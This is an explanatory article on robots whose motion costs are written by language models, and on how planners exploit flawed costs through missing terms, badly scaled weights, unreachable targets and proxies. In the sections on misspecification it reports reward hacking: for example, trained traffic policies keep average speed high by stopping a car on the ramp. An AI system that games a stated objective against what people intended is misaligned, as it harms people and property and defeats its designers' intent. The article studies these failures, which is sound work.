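# How robot controllers exploit flawed costs written by language models

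## How does an instruction become a cost that a robot optimizes as it moves?

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language and plan their own movements as they go. When a person types "open the drawer", a large language model turns the words into a cost function, a formula that scores any motion the robot might make, with lower scores being better. An optimizer uses a simulated model of the robot to search for a low-scoring motion, sends the start of that motion to the motors, and searches again from wherever the robot has ended up. It may do this many times a second. Nobody programs the movement, and the robot needs no training for the task.

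The robot's motion then depends on the formula the language model wrote, called the stated cost. The intended cost is what the person wanted scored, and it usually exists only in that person's head. If an unwanted motion scores better under the stated cost than the wanted one, the stated cost is misspecified, and a good optimizer will tend to choose the unwanted motion, which is called exploitation. The term doesn't imply intent, since the optimizer only compares numbers, but in a robot the lower-cost motion may involve a collision, a fall or a wrenched joint.

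Much of the literature uses rewards, where higher is better, instead of costs. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the same arguments apply to both.

### From words to code

The basic design dates from 2022 and 2023. With *Predictive Sampling*, Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022) released MuJoCo MPC, an open-source tool that plans robot motion in real time inside the physics simulator MuJoCo. They said its core limitation was that it plans only a short way ahead, and one remedy they suggested was to add a slower "high-level agent" that would act by setting the cost function. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same people, gave that job to a language model. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* used GPT-4 to write the cost and MuJoCo MPC to optimize it. Papers on later systems of this kind mostly present them by how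 they differ from this one.

Their pipeline calls the language model twice. In the first call, which they named the motion descriptor, the model fills in a form. For a robot arm with a five-fingered hand, one line of the form specifies which object the palm should approach, and another specifies which two objects should end up close together. Optional lines cover rotating an object, lifting it, or opening and closing a drawer or a faucet. For "open the drawer", the model specifies that the palm should go to the drawer handle and the drawer should end up open.

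The second call, the reward coder, turns the completed form into a few lines of Python. Its prompt lists the functions it may use and shows one example answer. Under the prompt's rules, the model must not invent functions, should use its best judgment when unsure of a value, and need not make the robot do things that the plan leaves out, "such as stopping the robot". In the code GPT-4 wrote for the drawer, the two lines that matter score the distance between the palm and the drawer handle and how far the drawer is from fully open.

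The first of those lines is easy to leave out because a person would never think to mention it. When Yu and colleagues removed the motion descriptor and sent the instruction directly to the reward coder, the model often scored only the opening of the drawer and omitted the hand. With both stages, the system handled about 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a method in which the model combines ready-made skills.

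### What the formula contains

MuJoCo MPC expects a cost of a particular shape, which Howell and colleagues write as

$$l(x,u) = \sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(x,u)\big)$$

Here *x* is the state of the world at one moment (joint angles, speeds, where the drawer is) and *u* is the command sent to the motors. Each *r* is a residual, a measured error that reaches zero when that part of the task is done. The function *n*, a norm, turns the error into a penalty that is smallest when the error is zero. It usually squares the error, which makes large errors count disproportionately more than small ones. Each *w* is a weight, zero or greater, that sets how much the term counts relative to the others. The tool can also adjust the total to favor or avoid risk, but it doesn't by default.

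A formula for one moment cannot rank whole motions, so the planner adds it up over a short stretch of the future:

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} l(x_t, u_t)$$

The stretch from 0 to *T* is the horizon, which is how far ahead the optimizer looks. It is often about a second.

In Language to Rewards, engineers wrote the residuals in advance and gave each a default weight. The main ones are these:

| Robot | Residual | Default weight |
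|---|---|---|
| Arm with hand | distance between two named things | 5 |
| Arm with hand | object's horizontal distance from its target | 5 |
| Arm with hand | object's height above or below its target | 10 |
| Arm with hand | drawer or faucet, distance from target opening | 10 |
| Four-legged | body's horizontal position | 0.3 |
| Four-legged | body height | 1.0 |
| Four-legged | heading | 0.3 |
| Four-legged | pitch (nose up or down) | 0.6 |
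| Four-legged | roll | 0.1 |
| Four-legged | forward, sideways and turning speed | 0.1 each |
| Four-legged | each foot's forward and sideways position | 1 each |
| Four-legged | each foot's height | 2 |

Yu and colleagues chose the weights so that the terms would have roughly the same magnitude. The model could set targets and switch terms on or off, but the functions it called for the drawer had no weight parameter.

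With these defaults and squared errors, the two terms for the drawer come to

$$l = 5\,d^2 + 10\,(q-1)^2$$

where *d* is the distance in meters from palm to handle and *q* is how far open the drawer is, from 0 to 1. Some arithmetic shows how the formula steers the arm. With the hand 40 cm away and the drawer shut, the cost is 0.8 + 10 = 10.8. Once the hand reaches the handle it is 10. With the hand still there and the drawer half open it is 2.5, and with the drawer fully open it is 0.

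The hand term adds very little to the total, but it is probably important. Without it, every candidate motion that fails to touch the drawer scores exactly 10, so a planner that looks only a second ahead can't tell which of them make progress. That would explain why the costs without a hand term failed, though this explanation comes from the formula, not from an experiment.

The same formula shows what misspecification means. The planner adds up the cost over time, so the total keeps growing while the drawer is still partly shut. A hard yank therefore scores better than a slow pull, even when both end with the drawer open and the hand on the handle. Neither term involves speed, the force on the handle or the objects inside the drawer. If the person wanted a gentle pull, the cost is misspecified because it ranks the yank higher.

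This too is a deduction, since Yu and colleagues do not report a drawer broken in this way. They did notice that the planner found movements too fast and agile for real hardware, so for their physical robot they added a regularization term, a penalty that engineers attach to every task to keep motion slow, smooth or gentle. Theirs penalized hand and joint speeds above set thresholds, and it also penalized moving objects quickly. The language model did not help design it. The paper demonstrates pushing and grasping on the real robot, and *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, the accompanying blog post by Yu and Xia (2023), adds opening a drawer.

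### Planning, moving, planning again

Model predictive control (MPC) turns the cost into movement. In the standard form given in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the controller solves for a sequence of commands over the horizon, applies only the first, measures the state again, and solves again. For the drawer, one cycle runs roughly as follows.

1. The controller takes in the current state: the arm's joint angles and speeds, and the positions of the handle and the drawer. In simulation these numbers are exact. On the real robot, Yu and colleagues had to estimate where objects were from camera images and depth measurements.
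2. The planner takes the plan left over from the previous cycle as its starting point. Engineers call this a warm start. The world has barely changed since the last cycle, so the old plan usually needs only small corrections.
3. From the measured state, the planner runs the physics model forward to the horizon under one or more candidate sequences of commands. Each simulated run is a rollout.
4. The planner adds up the cost along each rollout and uses the totals to improve the plan.
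5. The robot executes the beginning of the new plan, and the cycle starts over.

MuJoCo MPC runs two processes in parallel. One repeatedly reads the current command from the plan and sends it to the robot, while the other keeps revising the plan. The revisions are deliberately rough. Howell and colleagues argue that taking more than one optimization step per cycle usually makes no sense, because the problem would be out of date by the time the planner found the true minimum.

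Replanning gives the robot much of its resilience. If the hand slips off the handle, the next cycle plans from the hand's new position. But replanning corrects only errors in the motion, not errors in the cost, such as a missing term, because every cycle uses the same cost.

### Three ways to search

Planners differ in how they use the cost to improve a plan.

iLQG (short for iterative linear-quadratic-Gaussian) uses derivatives. It simulates the current plan and computes how small changes in each command would change the later states and the cost. From this it builds a simple local approximation of the problem, solves that backward from the end of the horizon, and tries out corrections of several sizes. The result tends to be smooth and accurate. It does need a cost with usable slopes, which is one reason why the norms in the formula have to be smooth.

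Predictive sampling uses no derivatives. It takes the current plan, makes a handful of randomly altered copies, simulates them all and keeps the one with the lowest cost. Howell and colleagues used ten candidates per cycle in their examples. They offered the method as a teaching baseline and were surprised by how well it performed against the more elaborate methods. Yu and colleagues used iLQG for the four-legged robot and predictive sampling for the arm, where fingers making and breaking contact cause sudden jumps in the cost that derivatives handle badly. The planner therefore finds a way to open the drawer by repeated guessing, and it compares the guesses only by the stated cost.

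Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, also simulates random variations, but it averages them instead of keeping one. If rollout *k* has total cost *J*<sub>k</sub>, its share of the average is

$$\omega_k = \frac{e^{-J_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\lambda}}$$

A rollout's share of the average shrinks quickly as its cost rises. If three rollouts have costs of 2.5, 3.5 and 10, and λ, the "temperature", is 1, their shares are about 73%, 27% and 0.04%. A lower temperature moves the average toward the single best rollout, and as λ approaches zero, MPPI behaves much like predictive sampling. Whether a given temperature is low depends on the scale of the costs, and therefore on the weights the language model wrote. *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) therefore readjusts λ in every cycle.

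None of the three uses any information about the task beyond the cost and the physics model. They differ in how quickly and smoothly they reach a low-cost motion, and perhaps in which low-cost motion they reach first.

### Penalties and limits

Every term so far has been a soft penalty, which the optimizer may accept in exchange for gains elsewhere. Suppose an engineer adds a penalty of 3 for touching a glass that stands by the drawer. The optimizer will still choose a plan that knocks the glass over if doing so lowers the drawer term by more than 3. A hard constraint is a limit that the plan may not cross, however much crossing it would lower the other terms.

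Hard constraints can conflict with each other or with the robot's situation, leaving the optimizer with no admissible plan when the robot may be in mid-stride. *DR-MPC* (2026), a paper on legged robots, describes the usual compromise. Limits on what the robot can physically command, such as the force at a foot, stay hard. Limits on the state, meaning the body's position and speed, become soft. The plan may exceed a soft limit by some amount (a "slack") but incurs a penalty that grows with the excess.

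Sampling planners also often treat restrictions as penalties in the cost. MuJoCo MPC does enforce one hard limit, clipping each sampled command to the range of the motors. But in Language to Rewards the language model could not write constraints, so anything a person would regard as forbidden had to be added to the cost as a penalty or left out.

### How much the language model may write

For the four-legged robot, GPT-4 mostly filled in numbers for torso height, pitch, heading, and how high to lift each paw, so an error would typically be a wrong target. For the arm, it chose terms from a short menu, so it could also leave one out, as happened with the drawer and the hand.

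Yu and Xia say they used a menu because the language models of the time still struggled to write a correct reward from scratch, and a user would have had to understand the code to correct a bad one. The menu made their 2023 system less flexible. For instance, it could not express a cost that changes over time. Menus are still used with far stronger models. In *Objectives as Policies*, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let the model pick terms, parameters and weights from a fixed library. In CoRAL, by contrast, the model may make up any term it can compute from the available measurements.

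Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024), in *NARRATE*, had GPT-4 write hard constraints as well as the cost, and believed they were the first to do so. One call to the model breaks the instruction into subtasks. A second call writes an objective and a list of constraints for each subtask, as free-form mathematics in CasADi, a software library for optimization. The system moves on to the next subtask when the cost falls below a threshold, the cost stops changing, or time runs out, so it also moves on when the robot is stuck.

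One of their examples is the instruction to move on top of the blue cube while avoiding the red and green ones. The model's objective is the squared distance between the gripper and a point above the blue cube. Its constraints take the form

$$d_{\min} - \lVert p - p_{\text{red}} \rVert \le 0$$

with *p* the position of the gripper and *p*<sub>red</sub> that of the red cube, and the same again for green. In words, the gripper must stay at least *d*<sub>min</sub> from the cube. No saving on the objective can buy a plan that comes closer. Ismail and colleagues added two constraints of their own to every task, one keeping the gripper above the table and one capping its speed.

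In simulation, with 50 runs per task, collisions caused 48% of attempts to stack four cubes to fail when the model wrote only a cost, and 2% when it also wrote constraints. When the task was building a pyramid, the figures were 58% and 2%. For a task where two arms carry a pan by its handles, the model wrote a constraint that keeps the grippers a fixed distance apart, which raised the success rate from 0% to 30%. Results for cleaning a plate, which involves few obstacles, were about the same with or without constraints.

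Still, a hard constraint applies only to the plan, which is based on a simplified model. NARRATE's planner treats the arm as a single point at the gripper that can move in any direction and turn about the vertical axis. A separate controller then makes the real arm follow the path. The distance formula above therefore covers the gripper's position but not the elbow or the width of whatever the gripper is holding. The plan also depends on position estimates, which can be wrong. On a real arm, three of ten stacking runs failed because of collisions, often mild ones, and Ismail and colleagues attribute the collisions in their hardware trials to a vision system that could be off by about a centimeter.

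They also state that nothing in the system verifies the constraints that the model writes, which may be the more serious gap. A constraint that the model omits has no effect, and one with the wrong distance is enforced as strictly as a correct one. Giving the model more freedom lets it express more of what the person wanted, but also allows more kinds of error. A model that fills in numbers can choose a bad target, and one that writes its own mathematics can also get a sign, a unit or the structure of a formula wrong.

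### Fast planner, slow author

The layers of such a system run at different speeds. In the simulated examples of Howell and colleagues, each plan update took 1 to 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 to 1,000 updates a second. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives tens or hundreds of updates a second as normal for robots. Systems that simulate many contacts in detail are slower. CoRAL's planner runs at 10 updates a second, between a language model that revises the cost about once a second at most and a joint controller that runs at 1,000 updates a second.

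In Language to Rewards, the language model wrote a cost when the user gave an instruction, and the controller used that cost unchanged until the next instruction. By default a plan ran for two seconds. Even at the slow end of MuJoCo MPC's range, the controller planned a hundred times in that period using the same few lines of code.

Those lines can cover very different things from one instruction to the next. In one demonstration, the user had the arm open the drawer, then put an apple inside while keeping the drawer open. For the second step, GPT-4 wrote three terms: one to bring the palm to the apple, one to bring the apple to the center of the drawer, and one to keep the drawer fully open. Then the user asked the robot to release the apple and move its hand away. GPT-4 cleared the old cost and wrote a new one to run for four seconds. Its only term was the palm's distance from its resting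 position, so the cost no longer depended on the apple or the drawer.

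## Why does an optimizer find the flaw in a cost?

The cost for releasing the apple counted only the palm's distance from its resting position. If two candidate motions bring the palm back equally quickly, they have the same cost even if one drags the apple out of the drawer, and which one the robot performs is down to chance. But if dragging the apple is a few milliseconds quicker, because the fingers don't have to open first, that motion has the lower cost, and a planner that finds it will choose it.

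If a cost omits something, such as the apple's position, changing it doesn't raise the cost. Often the omission does no harm, because changing the omitted thing doesn't lower the cost either. Yu and colleagues present the apple sequence as a success, although none of the terms GPT-4 wrote for that step involved opening the fingers. But when ignoring something saves a little time or effort, the optimizer favors motions that ignore it, so the harm no longer depends on chance.

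This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper treats a flawed reward as one that tracks the true objective over some range of behavior but isn't firmly tied to it, and shows that maximizing such a reward is likely to run into this problem in a wide range of environments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that, in language models, strong optimization pushes toward unusual outputs, where the reward stops tracking quality because its training examples covered them poorly. A handwritten cost has no training examples, but whoever checks it probably pictures ordinary motions, while the optimizer also searches unusual ones.

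### Weights as exchange rates

Terms that the cost does include can still be weighted badly. The planner minimizes a weighted sum, so the weights determine, for example, how many extra seconds it will spend to avoid a collision, whether or not anyone meant to set that tradeoff.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers a way to read the rate off. Take three outcomes for a car: it crashes, it stays parked, or it arrives. For some probability *p*, a rational planner is indifferent between staying parked and a gamble that ends in arrival with probability *p* and in a crash otherwise:

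$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrived}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashed})$$

Suppose a designer sets the rewards at 1 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −9 for crashing. Then *p* is 0.9, so the reward favors driving at any crash risk below 10%. Few people would accept one crash in ten trips, though the −9 may have looked severe. The paper converts *p* into kilometers driven per collision, which is easy to compare with the risk people tolerate. The method exposed problems in two published reward functions that had passed a simpler test.

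### A hand, a target and a cup

A small example shows how much can hang on one weight. A hand moves in a straight line to a target at distance *d*, at constant speed *v*, and stops there. The cost has two terms, both summed over time: the squared distance still to go, and *w* times the squared speed. After *t* seconds the hand has *d* − *vt* left to cover, and the trip takes *d*/*v* seconds, so

$$J(v) = \int_0^{d/v} \left[(d-vt)^2 + w v^2\right] dt = \frac{d^3}{3v} + w\,d\,v$$

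Moving faster shrinks the first part, because the hand spends less time away from the target, and increases the second. The total is lowest where the derivative, −*d*³/(3*v*²) + *wd*, equals zero. That gives the best speed and the lowest cost:

$$v^* = \frac{d}{\sqrt{3w}}, \qquad J^* = 2d^2\sqrt{\frac{w}{3}}$$

For a reach of half a meter, the numbers are as follows.

| Weight on speed, *w* | Best speed | Time taken | Kinetic energy, compared with *w* = 1 |
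|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 m/s | 1.7 s | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 m/s | 0.55 s | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.9 m/s | 0.17 s | 100 times |
| 0 | whatever the motors allow | as short as possible | limited only by the motors |

Neither 1 nor 0.01 looks absurd in code. The formula also makes every trip take √(3*w*) seconds, whatever the distance. With *w* = 1, the hand covers 10 cm at a gentle 0.06 m/s and a meter at 0.58 m/s, with 100 times the kinetic energy. A weight tuned on short reaches may therefore be wrong for long ones.

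Suppose a cup now stands on the straight path, and going around it lengthens the path from 0.5 to 0.6 m. With *w* = 1 and the remaining distance measured along the path, the straight path costs 0.289 and the detour 0.416 (ignoring any slowing of the hand by the cup), so the detour costs 0.127 more. If the penalty for hitting the cup is 0.2, the hand goes around it. If the penalty is 0.1, or if the cost doesn't mention the cup, the hand hits it.

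The threshold of 0.127 grows with the square root of *w*. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and a user, finding the hand too fast, has the speed weight *w* raised from 1 to 4. The hand now moves at half the speed, but the detour adds 0.254 to the cost, which is more than the penalty, so the optimizer sends the hand through a cup that it previously avoided.

The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose the cost adds 0.5 for every second of contact, and the hand touches the cup for 8 cm of its travel. Moving faster shortens the contact, so the best speed on the straight path rises from 0.29 to 0.40 m/s. The straight path's total is then 0.404, slightly below the detour's 0.416, so the optimizer still chooses it. The hand hits the cup with almost twice the kinetic energy it would have if the cost had no contact penalty.

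### Where costs go wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts flawed rewards into three kinds. Some give the right considerations the wrong weights, some measure the wrong thing, and some measure the right thing in only part of the relevant space or time. Costs that a language model writes for a planner can have all of these flaws. They can also set impossible targets or switch between stages at the wrong time.

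**Missing terms** are probably the hardest to prevent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward to a contract. Contracts between people leave things out because covering every case is impossible or too expensive, and the paper argues that a perfect reward is routinely unattainable for similar reasons. An instruction such as "open the drawer" is much shorter than a contract. Lu and colleagues fill some of the gaps with penalties that apply in every stage of a task, whatever the language model writes. They penalize abrupt changes of command, joint speed, large contact forces, and any movement of objects that the model didn't list to be moved. These penalties are soft, so the optimizer can still accept them in exchange for a lower cost elsewhere, as it did with the cup.

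**Badly scaled weights** are hard to recognize from the numbers alone. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 in one of CoRAL's generated costs made the planner effectively ignore some of the objectives. But Howell and colleagues hand-wrote a cost for a simulated humanoid with weights ranging from 0.01 on joint speed to 100 on head height, a ratio of 10,000 to 1, and the humanoid stands up and keeps its balance. A term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the typical size of its error, which depends on the units. If a model writes the hand's distance in centimeters but leaves its speed in meters per second, the distance term grows 10,000-fold and the best speed rises from 0.29 to 29 m/s. To prevent such mistakes, Lu and colleagues divide every residual by a scale in the same units before applying a weight.

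**Unreachable targets** keep drawing the robot toward them, however close it gets to its limits. The Language to Rewards prompt encouraged such targets by telling the model to assume that the robot is "capable of doing anything, even for the most challenging task". Suppose the model sets a foot height of 1 m for a leg that can lift its foot only 0.4 m. With the default weight of 2 and a squared error, another centimeter of height would lower the cost by about 0.024. Under the default weight for pitch, the planner would accept a tilt of up to 11 degrees to gain that centimeter. If the target were 0.41 m, the same centimeter would justify a tilt of only 1 degree. Lu and colleagues' system only partly reduces this effect. Its penalty on errors during the motion grows roughly linearly once the error is large, but its penalty on the final state of each plan squares the error beyond a set tolerance,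 so a target farther out of reach still has a stronger effect.

The prompt for the four-legged robot also told the model to assume that a good low-level controller would maintain balance in any reasonable pose. But the low-level controller was the planner, which optimized the cost the model wrote. The menu had terms for height, pitch and roll, but none for balance itself.

**A proxy that doesn't always match the goal** can mislead the planner even when it is the only term in the cost. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) describes a navigation test with two rooms joined by a doorway. The planner scored each plan by how close its predicted end point was to the goal, measured in a neural network's representation of the scene. In one example, the planner chose a plan that left the agent near the wall instead of taking it through the doorway. That plan had the best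 score, presumably because a spot by the wall counted as close to the goal. In a set of 100 episodes with distant goals, the agent ended in the wrong room 45.3% of the time.

Written costs contain proxies too. One term in Lu and colleagues' menu counts an object as held when both fingers touch it. A fingertip on each side of a cup satisfies that term, even if the grip is too weak to lift the cup.

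When the model splits a task into stages, it can write the **wrong condition for moving to the next stage**. The robot may start lifting before it has a grip if the condition is too loose, or keep trying for a precision it can't reach if the condition is too strict. Cicek and colleagues saw ambiguous or incomplete conditions in fewer than 10% of trials, but found that they mattered more than small errors in the weights.

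In Lu and colleagues' system, the stages run only forward, so if a cup slips after the grasping stage has ended, the controller can't return to that stage. Sometimes the robot recovers anyway because the later cost still includes a term such as "object held". The same kind of term caused a failure in simulation when the robot had to place an eraser on a box and let go. The last stage's cost still included "object held", which prevented the placement. After receiving a record of the failed run, the language model removed the term and added a stage for the eraser to settle, and the next attempt succeeded.

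Pan and colleagues give some idea of how often flaws lead to harm, though they studied trained policies, which are controllers learned in advance, rather than planners. They built nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. With five of them, the true reward fell as the models became more capable. This happened with one of the four rewards that had wrong weights, three of the four that measured the wrong thing, and the only one whose scope was too narrow. Nine cases are too few to rank the types of flaw, but they show that a flawed reward doesn't always lead to bad behavior.

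### The theory of omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when leaving something out of a cost must lead to a bad outcome in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Their model draws on the economics of principals and agents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) summarizes this field as the study of how to design incentives for someone whose actions are only partly visible.

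In the model, the state of the world consists of *L* attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lower bound. The robot receives an objective that increases with some of the attributes and omits the rest, and it maximizes that objective.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. If an unmentioned attribute were above that bound, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. That would improve the objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

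That need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's true utility must fall below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be closed and bounded for every *u*.) The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. The result then holds for every optimization algorithm and every incomplete choice of attributes.

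Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They gave the optimizer only two of the four. True utility rose at first, then leveled off and fell, and every possible pair ended in a loss. Because of the early rise, a short trial of such a system would look like a success.

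A robot arm only partly fits these assumptions. Speed and gentleness do compete, as the moving hand showed. But the theorem requires an objective that can always increase, while a residual reaches zero once the drawer is open. The arm can then gain only by opening the drawer sooner, and its motors limit how soon it can. Some things also don't compete for the same resources. A cup at the far end of the table is safe because the arm gains nothing by hitting it. And a weak arm can do only limited damage in two seconds. The theorem gives good reason to expect harm to omitted things that get in the way of the stated terms, but it doesn't predict how large that harm will be.

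One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze is to have the robot keep every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. Any gain on the stated objective is then a real gain. They concede that this is difficult because the list of unmentioned attributes is long and unknown. Lu and colleagues apply a soft version of this idea to one attribute by penalizing the robot for moving unlisted objects.

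Alternatively, the person can replace the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, and the only safe choice is to switch the robot off at once. It can help if the robot is "efficient", meaning that it sacrifices attributes the objective omits only when doing so improves the ones it includes. The person can then name the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the robot improve them a little, and update the list. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to the updates. A robot hand that crosses half a meter in 0.17 seconds moves too fast for anyone to revise its cost during the motion.

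### When the true cost is the wrong one

In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a planner can do badly even when its cost states exactly what the person wants. Their planner drove a simulated car and looked only 5 steps ahead, while the task lasted 15 or 20 steps. They compared it with the same planner using a substitute cost. A search program chose the substitute by trying 85 sets of weights and keeping the one whose actual drive scored best under the true cost.

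In one scenario, a slow car blocks the lane. Changing lanes raises the cost immediately, because the planner's car has to cross a lane line, and the benefit of higher speed builds up only after the fifth step. Under the true cost, the planner therefore slowed down and stayed behind the slow car. The substitute cost penalized staying in the center of the lane, so the planner changed lanes, which reduced the true cost of the drive by 86%.

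In another scenario, the car had to move right, past a human driver. The best solution was to slow down and let the other car by, but the planner didn't find it because it searches only near its current plan. The substitute cost raised the penalty for being far from the right lane and *lowered* the penalty for collisions. The car then braked and merged behind the other driver, and the true cost fell by 24%.

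In the last scenario, a human driver hadn't yet chosen a lane. The planner didn't account for the information it would soon receive, so it braked and picked a lane arbitrarily. With a substitute cost that put more weight on speed, it waited until the other driver had committed to a lane, which reduced the true cost by 49%.

The moving hand behaves in a similar way. Let the true weight on speed be 1, and let a planner look one second ahead, consider only constant speeds and replan continuously. Over that second, a plan costs *d*² − *dv* + *v*²/3 + *wv*², which is lowest at

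$$v = \frac{d}{2/3 + 2w}$$

With *w* = 1 the hand is too slow, because the planner counts only the first second of the benefit of getting closer. The whole half-meter motion then has a true cost of 0.38. If the planner instead receives *w* = 1/6, the true cost falls to 0.25. (Both hands slow down as they approach, so these figures don't compare directly with the earlier ones for constant speed.)

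In the scenario with the undecided driver, a substitute tuned on fewer than five starting positions often did worse than the true cost on new starting positions. Still, the substitute with the lower collision penalty produced the better drive with that planner, although someone who read it would probably call it misspecified. Whether a cost is right depends partly on the optimizer that will use it, and a language model that writes the cost from an instruction may know little about that optimizer.

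### When the flaw stays hidden

A flaw has no effect until the optimizer finds a motion that exploits it, and a weak optimizer may never find one. Suppose one in 1,000 random variations of a plan exploits the flaw. A planner that tries ten variations per cycle has a 1% chance of finding one in any given cycle, but about an 86% chance over 200 cycles. With 1,000 variations per cycle, the number that Lu and colleagues use, the chance is 63% in a single cycle. These figures treat the samples as independent, which is only roughly true because each cycle samples around the previous plan. Sampling this way can also make a discovery last, because once predictive sampling has found a lower-cost plan, it starts the next cycle from that plan.

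Howell and colleagues note that faster computation improves predictive control. Their simulated four-legged robot often struggled to climb a steep slope on slower machines, but giving the planner more time per simulated second could get it up the slope under the same cost. By the same logic, a faster computer may expose a flaw in the cost that never showed on a slower one.

Pan and colleagues measured something similar in trained policies. In their traffic simulation, the flawed reward was the cars' average speed. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, which slightly delayed the others. Larger models kept the average speed high by stopping the car on the ramp for good. Such changes were sudden in four of the nine cases. Giving the policy finer control of its cars also lowered the true reward but barely changed the flawed one. Planners also become more capable with more samples and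 finer control, but these results don't show whether their behavior shifts as suddenly.

Keeping the optimizer weak isn't much of a safeguard, because a weak optimizer also misses the motions people want. The same is true of a short horizon, which keeps the optimizer from finding exploits whose benefit comes only later but also produces shortsighted behavior like that of the car stuck behind the slow driver.

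Replanning doesn't remove a flaw either, since every cycle uses the same cost. It lets Howell and colleagues' simulated humanoid stand up again after being knocked down, but it can also undo a helpful disturbance. If a bystander pushes the robot's hand away from the cup, the robot replans from the new position and moves its hand toward the cup again, unless the detour now has a lower cost.

*Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) reports a persistent planning error on a real off-road robot. The paper doesn't attribute the planner's cost to a language model. The robot was following a path closely and at speed when its planner began to choose a line that cut inside the path. The planner kept computing new solutions from the robot's current position, and they kept cutting the corner. After about two seconds, the robot was close to dense vegetation and a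 person had to intervene. The paper rules out the model of the robot's motion as the cause and attributes the error to both the cost and the search. The weight on staying near the path was probably too low, and none of the sampled motions came close enough to the path.

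## What physical behavior can a flawed cost produce?

The off-road robot was in danger because dense vegetation grew where its planner cut the corner. Arms and legged robots can do harm in more ways, by moving too violently, hitting things or pressing on them too hard, falling over, or straining their own joints. These problems often occur together, since an arm that moves too fast also hits harder.

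Engineers wrote the cost or reward in most of the documented cases, often for simulated robots, and language models wrote it in only a few. The engineer-written cases are still a useful comparison because an optimizer works the same way whoever wrote the formula.

### Violent and jerky motion

The cost for opening the drawer favored a hard yank because it counted time but not speed, force or abrupt changes of command. GPT-4 wrote other costs of this kind for the simulated arm. For "flip the bowl", Yu and colleagues show a cost based on the palm's distance from the bowl and the bowl's rotation, with a target of 180 degrees. Slapping the bowl over would probably lower that cost sooner than grasping it and turning it gently. Their success test would not have distinguished the two, because it only checked that the bowl ended upside down. They don't report a slapped bowl, so this example is inferred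 from the formula.

Yu and colleagues report that the planner's fast maneuvers in simulation were "beyond the capabilities of current real hardwares". This is the main hardware evidence for violent motion under costs written by a language model, but it is limited because they give no speeds or forces and don't describe a damaged robot. It does show that the costs alone didn't keep the motion within what a real arm could do.

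The regularization term they added for the real arm has five parts.

| What the part penalizes | Factor | When it applies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the hand | 3 | hand speed above 0.3 | keep the hand slow |
| Velocity of the joints | 1 | overall joint speed above 0.7 | prevent jerky motion |
| Velocity of the object | 0.05 | always | keep objects moving slowly |
| Difference between the hand's velocity and the object's | 0.1 | hand within 0.1 of the object | discourage tossing or spinning the object in the hand |
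| Gripper opening | 0.4 | always; the target is open beyond 0.1 from the object and closed within it | produce a cleaner grasp |

The paper gives no units, but the thresholds are presumably 0.3 m/s for the hand, 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) per second for the joints, and 10 cm for the distance to the object. The first two parts of the penalty are zero below their speed thresholds. Above them, the whole velocity counts, not just the excess, so the penalty starts with a jump.

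How well this restrains the arm depends on the rest of the cost. As an illustration, treat each part as a separate squared error with a weight of 1 (the paper doesn't state the weight), ignore the joints, and use the default weights for the simulated arm. If the task is only to bring the palm to an apple 40 cm away, the best constant speed is exactly 0.3 m/s, because going faster adds more in penalty than it saves. If the task is to open a drawer whose handle is 40 cm away, every second with the drawer shut also adds 10 to the cost. Above the threshold, the cost of the reach is then

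$$J(v) = \frac{4.11}{v} + 3.6\,v$$

The cost is lowest, at 7.7, when the hand moves at about 1.07 m/s. At 0.3 m/s it would be 13.7. The penalty that holds the hand to the threshold in one task therefore allows more than three times that speed in another. Adding the joint speeds would slow the hand somewhat.

It is unclear whether the language model or the engineers' software adds the term to each cost. The code shown for the real robot calls a function named `set_sim2real_regularization_reward()`. The prompts printed in the paper don't list this function, and they tell the model not to invent new ones. But those prompts are for the simulated robots, and the project page lists separate prompts for the real arm. The engineers may have told the model to write the call, or their own code may have inserted it. If the model writes the call, it can also leave it out, as it often left out the hand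 when the task was to open a drawer.

A model can also include a penalty on effort but make it too small to matter. Cicek and colleagues print a complete cost that GPT-4o wrote for pushing a cutting board over the edge of a table and picking it up by the handle. They required a term for control effort, and the model gave it a weight of 0.001, while the weights for the task range from 8 to 32. In the picking phase, an action of size 1 adds as much to the total as a position error of 0.05 mm. The formula has no penalty on the speed of the hand or the force of contact. Even so, Cicek and colleagues report no violent motion, and their real arm took between 9 and 25 seconds per task on average. Other parts of the system probably limited the arm's motion, since the planner clips every action and a low-level controller lets the joints yield.

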